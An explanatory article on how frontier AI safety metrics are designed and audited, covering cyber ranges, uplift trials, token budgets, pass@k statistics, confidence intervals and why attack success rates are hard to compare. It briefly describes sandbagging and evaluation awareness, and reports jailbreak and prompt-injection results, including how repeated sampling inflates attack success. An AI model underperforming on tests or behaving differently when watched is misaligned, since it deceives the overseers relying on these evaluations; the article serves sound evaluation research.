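# How metrics for frontier AI safety evaluations are designed and audited

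## What is a safety metric, and what is it used to decide?

A safety metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system, its safeguards or its developer into a number used to assess safety. Two such numbers are the share of hacking tasks that a system completes and the share of harmful requests that it refuses. Developers, outside testers and governments use these metrics to judge whether a system is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release.

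Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do at the time, though the category has no sharp boundary. The UK government tests such models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute picks systems that are likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose ability, and it can use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to identify them. It acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems.

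A safety evaluation tests a frontier AI model, or the product built around it, for a property relevant to harm. The metric is the rule for calculating a number from the results.

### What the tests are tests of

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, sorts tests by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before its developer has added safety measures. Testers may retrain the model, rework their prompts and connect the model to software tools, within the limits of what a plausible attacker could manage. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the safety measures work once they have been added, for example against "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's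 refusals. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in making a model break its safety rules under a stated procedure. In an uplift study, one group of people works on a task with the AI model while a control group uses something else, such as web search only. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

Confusing a model's capabilities with its safeguards leads people to misread its scores. A model that refuses every hacking request will score zero on a set of hacking tasks because of those refusals. It may still be very good at hacking if someone gets around them.

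Some tests fall outside the Forum's headings. Tests of behaviour look at what a model tends to do by default, such as lying or going beyond its assigned task. Grey and Segerie (2025) call this "propensity" in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the evaluation literature, and list it alongside capability and "control", which is whether safety measures still work when a model tries to get round them. Tests of a developer's practices examine the company rather than the model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an explainer from the American public broadcaster NPR, counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations. *Frontier AI auditing* proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information.

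### One metric in eight steps

One safety metric is the share of cyber tasks completed by an AI agent, which is a model that can use tools and take many actions without a person directing each one. This metric counts what the agent produces, but leaves out the cost of the work and any harm in the world. Getting from the agent to a decision takes eight steps: construct, threat model, tasks, elicitation, scorer, aggregation, threshold, and decision. People make choices at every step, and different choices can give different numbers for the same model.

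The construct is the property the designer wants to measure, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. Nobody can safely observe that ability directly, so testers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. A designer who thinks of the ability as knowledge will write exam questions, while one who thinks of it as action will have the agent attack a practice network. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, and the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks treats them as separate kinds of benchmark.

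The threat model, which describes who could cause what harm and how, comes next. The Forum's report finds that developers are converging on two concerns: that AI will let people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and that AI will carry out whole attacks alone. For the first concern, AISI recommends prompts that reflect a novice's limited experience, perhaps copied from real conversations. A professional hacker's prompts would probably get the model to solve more tasks than a novice's would.

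AISI uses two main task formats. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden item, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must chain many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results on both for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag challenges. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. The share completed therefore ranged from zero to 73%, depending on the tasks. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower, so the zero doesn't show how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

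Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget, to bring out what a model can do. Budget matters a great deal in cyber testing, where testers often cap it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, perhaps enough to cross a threshold. AISI later measured a similar effect on the time horizon, a metric proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the frontier horizon for cyber tasks at 80% success rises from roughly 2 hours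 to roughly 14 when the cap is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

Testers don't necessarily need to use the largest budget they can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, considers a score at one fixed budget good enough where performance levels off early, but less useful where it keeps climbing. On a health benchmark that AISI ran, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI has also kept a low budget cap in some of its work so that time horizons stay measurable and comparable across models.

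The scorer decides whether a run counts as a success, and can be a program, a person or another AI model. If the task is to find a flag, a program can easily check whether the agent submitted the right one. For open-ended answers, which are harder to score, AISI uses AI graders that follow experts' marking schemes, and calibrates them against scores from human experts. A more lenient grader raises the share of runs counted as successes. A scorer can also give partial credit, which AISI suggests for tasks that are still too difficult for current models, because scores of zero don't show how close a model is to succeeding.

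Aggregation turns many runs into one number, and the same runs can give several correct numbers. In its ten attempts on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished the range 30% of the time and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. If a range counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, the score is 100%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a cyber benchmark, uses "pass@3", which credits a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 66% of the time under that rule. The higher figure is arguably the relevant one for an attacker who can simply try again.

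A threshold is a level of a metric, or a described capability, at which a developer or a law requires some action. For cyber, companies mostly define thresholds by describing capabilities in words. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, OpenAI's "High" level includes a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and one of Meta's levels is the automated compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection. The comparison also shows that applying thresholds still takes judgement, because developers have no shared definition of "significant" uplift and no agreed standard of evidence for deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. It is not obvious what percentage of completed tasks would meet these descriptions. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a success rate of 3 in 10 on The Last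 Ones does not show whether the model could compromise a hardened target. Testing that would require adding defences, which would probably lower the success rate.

How a safety test should be designed depends on the decision its results will inform. A company deciding whether to offer a model to the public needs to test the version with refusals and filters switched on. A company deciding how closely to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) during training should assume that a thief would strip out the refusals, and test without them. The same agent may complete most of the tasks in the second test and hardly any of the same tasks in the first.

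### How safety metrics differ from commercial ones

A company that sells a coding assistant wants a high score on coding tests and will work hard to get it. On a test of dangerous capability a low score is the convenient one, since a high score can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. Nobody has to cheat for this to matter: a tester who stops improving the prompts a little early gets a lower number. (With safeguards the convenient direction flips. There the developer wants a high refusal rate, and has a reason to attack gently.)

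Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by the people who run the test or by the model. Grey and Segerie cite research in which language models could be made to fail dangerous-capability tests while keeping up their general scores. A related worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* said that sandbagging by models of their own accord did not yet appear to be a significant risk. In autumn 2026 NPR quoted an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

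Commercial metrics mostly describe typical performance, whereas safety evaluators may be worried about a rare event. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. A test with 1,000 trials would miss it about 99% of the time, but a product used a million times a day would produce about ten cases daily.

A genuine success on a test shows that a model has a capability, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks one, since someone else might prompt it better or the run may have hit its token cap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns about this problem with fixed budgets. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded failure for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin and treating results as valid for a limited time, because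 outsiders often find better techniques soon after a release.

Some of the field's terms come from older kinds of testing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, a hacking quiz could give the same score every time and still be a poor guide to whether a model can break into computer systems. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people or systems optimise for it. Training a model to refuse the exact requests in a safety benchmark will raise its refusal rate but may not make it safer. A metric audit is a check that a reported number supports the claim made from it, done by someone who neither designed the metric nor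 benefits from it.

### Who uses the numbers

Developers are the first users of safety metrics. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a document that names capabilities the company would find intolerable without safeguards and connects test results to decisions about training and release. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers can build up evidence in stages. The least demanding is to compare a new model with an older one the company has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the company can infer that it poses no greater biological risk. A more capable model may need tests of particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a bioweapon. If no bottleneck seems to remain, the developer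 can simulate a large part of the attack with harmless stand-ins, with and without the model's help. In practice, developers often run these stages in parallel or go back and forth between them.

Outside evaluators such as METR, and government institutes such as AISI, check companies' claims and look for what the companies missed. AISI considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. It uses its own results to decide how much more testing to do. In the pilot scheme it has described, worrying results from quick automated tests trigger slower work by human experts. Regulators have less to act on so far. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it, and the steps that six companies' executives agreed to at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary.

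SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before its release in 2026. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to allow five business days for the evaluation. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately had only four business days to complete it.

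## How do output, efficiency and outcome measures differ?

The four business days that SecureBio spent on Astra were an input, a resource that went into the work. The resulting assessment was an output. If OpenAI then fixed a problem and fewer people came to harm, the reduction in harm would be an outcome. These terms come from public administration, where an agency can produce a lot of output and still do little good.

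### The definitions in American law

Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, most US federal agencies have to set goals, measure their performance and report to Congress. Congress revised the law through the *GPRA Modernization Act of 2010*, which became law in January 2011. The amended definitions of output, efficiency and outcome measures are in title 31 of the U.S. Code, section 1115, *Federal Government and agency performance plans*.

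An output measure is "the tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort", expressed in numbers or words. An efficiency measure is the ratio of a programme's inputs, such as costs or employee hours, to its outputs or outcomes. An outcome measure is "an assessment of the results of a program activity compared to its intended purpose".

The statute is slightly inconsistent about outputs. Its definition of an output measure covers activity and effort, but its definition of an efficiency measure describes outputs as the amount of products or services delivered. An agency could therefore count either the inspections it started or those it finished. The second, narrower meaning is more useful for AI tests, because the number of attempts at a task is much less informative than the number that succeeded.

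The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (1993), a report on the original bill, illustrates the difference with job training. The number of people who complete a course is an output, and an increase in their long-term employment rate is an outcome. Dividing the budget by either number gives an efficiency measure, and the two ratios can move in opposite directions. A shorter course would probably cost less per graduate but might cost more per person who ends up in a job.

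Section 1115 requires each agency's annual plan to have "a balanced set of performance indicators", including, as appropriate, customer service, efficiency, output and outcome indicators. The statute doesn't include a reason, and the best available explanation is in the Senate report, written 17 years before the amendments. The committee complained that agencies relied too much on outputs and neglected outcomes, which it thought usually matter most for policy. It still considered outputs useful to managers, especially alongside unit costs.

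According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012), a weakness of outcome measures is that a natural disaster or a recession can change a programme's figures even if the programme is run exactly as before. The city of Sunnyvale, California, which the Senate committee held up as a model, tracked both kinds of measure. Its targets included police reaching emergencies within 5.6 minutes 90% of the time and a crime rate in the lowest quarter for cities of its size. Police have much more control over their response times than over the crime rate, but residents presumably care more about crime.

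When a goal cannot be expressed in numbers, the White House budget office can let an agency describe a "minimally effective" programme and a successful one in words. The U.S. Code requires these descriptions to be precise enough for an accurate, independent judgement of whether the programme meets them. AI companies' cyber thresholds are worded much more loosely, so an outsider would struggle to judge whether they have been met.

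### Applying the terms to AI

The evaluation literature has no agreed classification of its metrics, and the translation of the statute's terms to AI is this text's own. An output measure becomes a count or rate of what a system or programme produces, such as tasks solved or harmful requests refused. An efficiency measure is a ratio of resources, such as money, computing power or human effort, to outputs or outcomes. An outcome measure covers the result that matters in the world, such as whether people with AI access complete a dangerous task, or whether harm occurs. (Customer service has no obvious counterpart in a test of whether a model can hack, so it drops out.)

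These measures are difficult to apply to AI safety evaluations because better results are not always desirable. A job-training programme has a purpose that the public supports, so better results are good. In a hacking test, the model works towards an attacker's purpose, so better results are bad for everyone else. Safeguards and safety programmes exist to prevent harm, so better results are good again. Before classifying a metric, it therefore helps to ask whether it describes the model, the model's safeguards, or the safety programme of a developer or evaluator. The table gives one possible metric for each combination, though some would be very hard to collect.

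| What the metric describes | Output | Efficiency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Steps completed in a simulated network attack | Tokens used per completed attack | Real break-ins that attackers achieve with the model's help |
| Its safeguards | Share of harmful requests refused | Hours of expert work per successful jailbreak | Harm done by users who get past the safeguards |
| The safety programme | Tests run and reports published | Staff hours per serious flaw found | Serious flaws found and fixed before release |

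Tests and reports are outputs because a company could double the number of both without changing anything about its models. Fixing a flaw is closer to an outcome because attackers can no longer use it, though they might never have found it or might find another way in. AISI has had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its staging environment, a test copy of its systems with the same defences as the live version. Every model found something worth patching. The number of findings is an output, while the patches bring AISI closer to its goal of preventing break-ins.

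When a tester breaks through a model's safeguards, that is a bad result for the safeguards but a good one for the testing programme. If a company reports "200 jailbreaks found", the count alone doesn't show whether its safeguards are weak or its testers are diligent.

To interpret an efficiency measure, the reader also needs to know whose resources it counts. The expert hours in the safeguards row are the attacker's, so a higher number is better. A developer could instead calculate its own computing cost per harmful request blocked, and would want that number to be low. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* mentions an efficiency measure already in use for models, on which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest "success rate per token" across a range of autonomous tasks. This measure divides output by resources, while the statute divides resources by output, but both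 ratios give the same information.

### A worked example: the 32-step attack

Some of the most widely cited numbers on AI hacking come from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, and nearly all of them measure outputs. In results AISI published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

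In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

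The step count gives equal weight to early reconnaissance and the final takeover of the network, so Opus 4.6's 16 steps do not represent half the danger of a full takeover. A half-finished intrusion could be very useful to a human hacker who can take over from there, but useless to a novice.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine combined successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

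#### What the attacks cost

AISI did not publish a price, but it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, so ten attempts could use at most 1 billion. Counting failed attempts, the earlier Mythos Preview therefore used at most about 333 million tokens per completed attack, and the newer version at most about 167 million. The true figures may be lower, since a model that finishes early doesn't use its full budget.

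Turning those ceilings into an efficiency measure that matters to an attacker would require knowing how many tokens each model actually used, the price of those tokens, and the time spent by anyone supervising the attack. One could then compare the total cost with that of hiring a human expert for the 20 hours AISI thinks the attack would take. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting performance across a wide range of computing budgets rather than at one, which gives information about both poorly funded and well-funded attackers.

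Figures from outside the laboratory raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase may partly reflect spending rather than a leap in the model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

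Results from curl, a heavily audited open-source program, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl may be unusually hard to find flaws in, so this result is weak evidence about other software. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at exploiting known flaws, but that its advantage at finding new ones on a fixed budget is less certain. Comparing how many vulnerabilities old and new models find per dollar would help to resolve this uncertainty.

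#### Attacks on defended networks

The rise from 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence about well-defended companies, because it measures more success at the same undefended task, which begins after the attacker has already got into the network.

AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. A model's completion rate on such a range would be a much better guide to the danger it poses to a typical large company, but it would still be an output measure, because no real organisation loses anything in a simulation. An outcome measure would have to count real break-ins. That count would depend on how many people try, which companies they choose and how quickly defenders install patches, as well as on the model, just as Sunnyvale's crime rate depended on more than the work of its police.

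### Borderline cases

A time horizon is expressed in units of time, but it measures how long tasks take human experts, not how efficiently a model completes them. For example, the AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it can use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The model's horizon would be the same whether it took one minute or several hours, and whether it cost a few cents or a few hundred dollars.

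A time horizon is better understood as an output measure than as an efficiency measure. It uses human time to measure how difficult tasks are. The token cap limits how many tokens the model can use on each task, but the horizon doesn't show how many it used. To judge whether the model is a cheap substitute for an expert, one would need the cost of its runs on the same tasks.

Uplift trials are borderline for a different reason. They count as outcome measures here because they measure what people manage to do, but they measure it in a laboratory. Volunteers who complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure haven't had to obtain restricted materials or avoid the police, and most presumably don't want to hurt anyone. A large uplift is a reason to expect more harm, but it doesn't measure how much more.

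An uplift trial shows the effect of an AI model better than a count of real incidents does. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes performance measurement from programme evaluation. For a federal programme for homeless veterans, performance measurement might track the overall rate of homelessness, while programme evaluation would test whether the rate is lower than it would have been without the programme. An uplift trial resembles programme evaluation because its control group shows what people can do without the model. A count of incidents lacks this comparison. If the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks doubled next year, the model might have caused the increase, or criminals might have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

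### Other ways to classify metrics

Sorting metrics into output, efficiency and outcome measures shows how far each one is from measuring the harm it is used to warn about. Other classifications are better for working out when a warning will come and what a developer should do about it.

Metrics can also be divided into leading indicators, which change before the event of interest, and lagging indicators, which change afterwards. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI, and treat capability evaluations as leading indicators of whether it could take over that work. They also propose that companies look back at defects in their work and examine how much human and automated review the work had received. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that these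 retrospectives are lagging indicators. They can show that oversight has been slipping, but perhaps only after a serious mistake has got through.

The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is more useful than the one between outputs and outcomes for judging whether there will be time to act. The two distinctions overlap only partly. An uplift trial, for example, measures an outcome but is also a leading indicator of harm. A leading indicator may also fail to predict what follows. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how directly rising benchmark scores translate into productivity at work, where people have to fit AI tools into their existing routines.

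Risk managers in other industries pair key risk indicators with key control indicators. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt the idea to AI in the following steps:

1. Someone sets a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think that this should in principle be the job of regulators.
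2. The developer chooses a risk indicator, such as the model's performance on certain hacking tasks, and a control indicator, such as how often its safeguards work.
3. The developer sets a threshold for each. If the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold.

For a given tolerance and risk threshold, there is a minimum control threshold that keeps the risk acceptable. In the statute's terms, the tolerance describes an outcome, while the indicators are mostly outputs. A risk model has to connect the two, and it may rely heavily on expert judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task an AI model would have to master to raise a crime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. It is hard to know how accurate the answers would be, but without some estimate of this kind there is no principled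 way to decide how good the safeguards need to be.

Pairing risks with controls works best of these schemes for deciding what a developer must do next, provided someone sets the thresholds. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic has reported metrics on AI's role in its development work and on the company's ability to oversee its AI agents, but has not proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits.

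Metrics labeled "risk indicators" also vary in how close they are to real harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for judging companies' frameworks, recommends that key risk indicators include, where reasonable, signals from outside model testing, such as increased use of AI in successful cyberattacks. A benchmark score, which is an output, and a rise in real attacks, which is much closer to an outcome, could therefore both be key risk indicators.

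Metrics can also be grouped by data source. The proposals by Chan and colleagues draw on sources including capability tests, controlled trials, staff surveys, time tracking, incident records and spending. This grouping is the most practical for deciding who should collect a number and who could check it. For instance, outsiders can estimate a company's research headcount from public sources, but they would need the company's cooperation to see its internal incident records. The source doesn't determine what a number measures, however, because the same incident log could supply both an output measure, the number of reports that staff filed, and an outcome measure, the damage that the incidents caused.

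## What can a score or a failure rate show?

Most safety benchmarks produce output measures, and most of those are simple proportions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests with a given yes-or-no result, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Proportions are easy to calculate, but people often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support.

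### What each metric calculates

In the table, p is the chance that a model succeeds on one attempt at one task, and k is the number of attempts.

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | successes ÷ attempts | How often does a single attempt work? |
| At least one success in k attempts ("pass@k") | 1 − (1 − p)^k | Will the model succeed for someone who keeps trying? |
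| Success in all k attempts ("pass^k") | p^k | Can someone rely on the model every time? |
| Refusal rate | harmful requests refused ÷ harmful requests sent | How often does the model turn down requests it should turn down? |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests sent | How often does it turn down requests it should answer? |
| Attack success rate | successful attacks ÷ attacks tried, or goals achieved ÷ goals tried | How often do attackers get what they want under the stated procedure? |
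| Composite score | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where the weights w add up to 1 and each s is a score | How good is the model overall, if the weights are right? |

Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests and be useless. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The refusal rate on malicious requests alone would have shown only the improvement.

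Even the pair of rates can hide how often a model fails at least one of two matching tasks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes one called NESSiE that credits a model only if it both withholds forbidden information and provides authorised information on a matching task. A model that succeeds at each half 90% of the time could succeed at both in as few as 80% of the pairs.

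### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Under these assumptions, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can try 100 times.

Real attempts often break those assumptions. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

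The likely reason is that the model is vulnerable in some scenarios and almost immune in others. If each of 100 harmful requests has a 1% chance of working, about 63 of them will work at least once in 100 attempts each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only that one request will ever work, however many attempts are made. The formula can also underestimate how often repeated attempts succeed, since a human attacker may learn from failed ones.

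Testers can avoid part of this problem by calculating the metric for each task and then averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) recommend in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the standard estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This is the share of all groups of k recorded attempts that include at least one success. The estimate for success in all k attempts is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

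Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of 71% for at least one success in three attempts and just under 1% for three successes in a row. Putting 30% straight into the formulas in the table gives 66% and 2.7%. On average, this shortcut underestimates the chance of at least one success and overestimates the chance of success every time. With only ten attempts, though, both methods give very uncertain estimates. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against the worse mistake of treating the many test cases run on a single piece of code as separate attempts to write it.

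One success may be enough for an attacker, but a company that uses a model to screen dangerous requests needs it to work every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models succeed at least once with how often they succeed every time, by running 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times.

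A benchmark that sends each prompt once cannot show whether a model responds inconsistently to the same prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) compared four older models. The models looked similar with up to three responses per prompt, but their failure rates differed substantially with 20 to 100.

### How precise is a failure rate?

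If a model fails 10 of 500 trials, its observed failure rate is 2%, but another 500 trials would probably give a slightly different rate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. Here it is about 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. If testers repeated the 500 trials many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The formula is only approximate when there are few failures, and an exact method gives an interval of about 1.0% to 3.6%.

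*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how well models adapt to a user's state, is unusual in reporting exact intervals. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. Models given special instructions for adapting to the user failed in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 without them. Even if the two set-ups were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

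Most benchmark papers make it hard to spot such cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

#### When there are no failures

A failure rate of zero should also be reported with an interval. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate after zero failures in n trials is about 3 ÷ n.

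The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. On a more general prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts.

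Rarer harms take more trials to rule out. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a clean result on a typical benchmark is good evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. On a benchmark with 520 prompts, a model that causes harm once in 100 responses would get a clean result only about 0.5% of the time. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 responses would get one 59% of the time, and one that does so half as often would get one 77% of the time, so a clean result would do little to distinguish those two models.

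#### Independent trials and the conditions of use

All these intervals assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the model. If the 500 trials were really 50 prompts sent ten times each, they would contain much less information about how the model handles other prompts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave about 14. Running the same tasks again would barely have reduced the larger margin, because the uncertainty was mostly about tasks the agent had never tried. For the same reason, 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a 1% failure rate across the requests people will send if those trials used only 30 prompts.

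A confidence interval can't correct for testing under the wrong conditions. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was working in a constrained coding environment. This result puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on the attack's success rate, but only in that environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

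Even in the right setting, a test may contain a very different mix of requests from the one a model receives in use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The older model Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1%). After the adjustment, it would comply with a self-harm request about once in 91,000 queries and with a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000. These estimates apply to ordinary use and would be far too low for someone who is deliberately sending harmful requests.

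### Why two published rates may not be comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Many published comparisons fail at least one condition.

Comparing success rates can mislead when one attack gets more attempts than another. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the established method generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. The difference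 between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% against the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scorers, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of these methods comes from repetition.

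Prompt sets differ as well. In the study of 17 methods, attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more than 80% of the time on prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in this category. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high attack success rate doesn't show that a model is unsafe if the questions it answered were harmless.

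Scorers can create differences between equally safe models. The rate that testers observe is, on average:

observed rate = (true rate × share of real successes that the scorer catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes)

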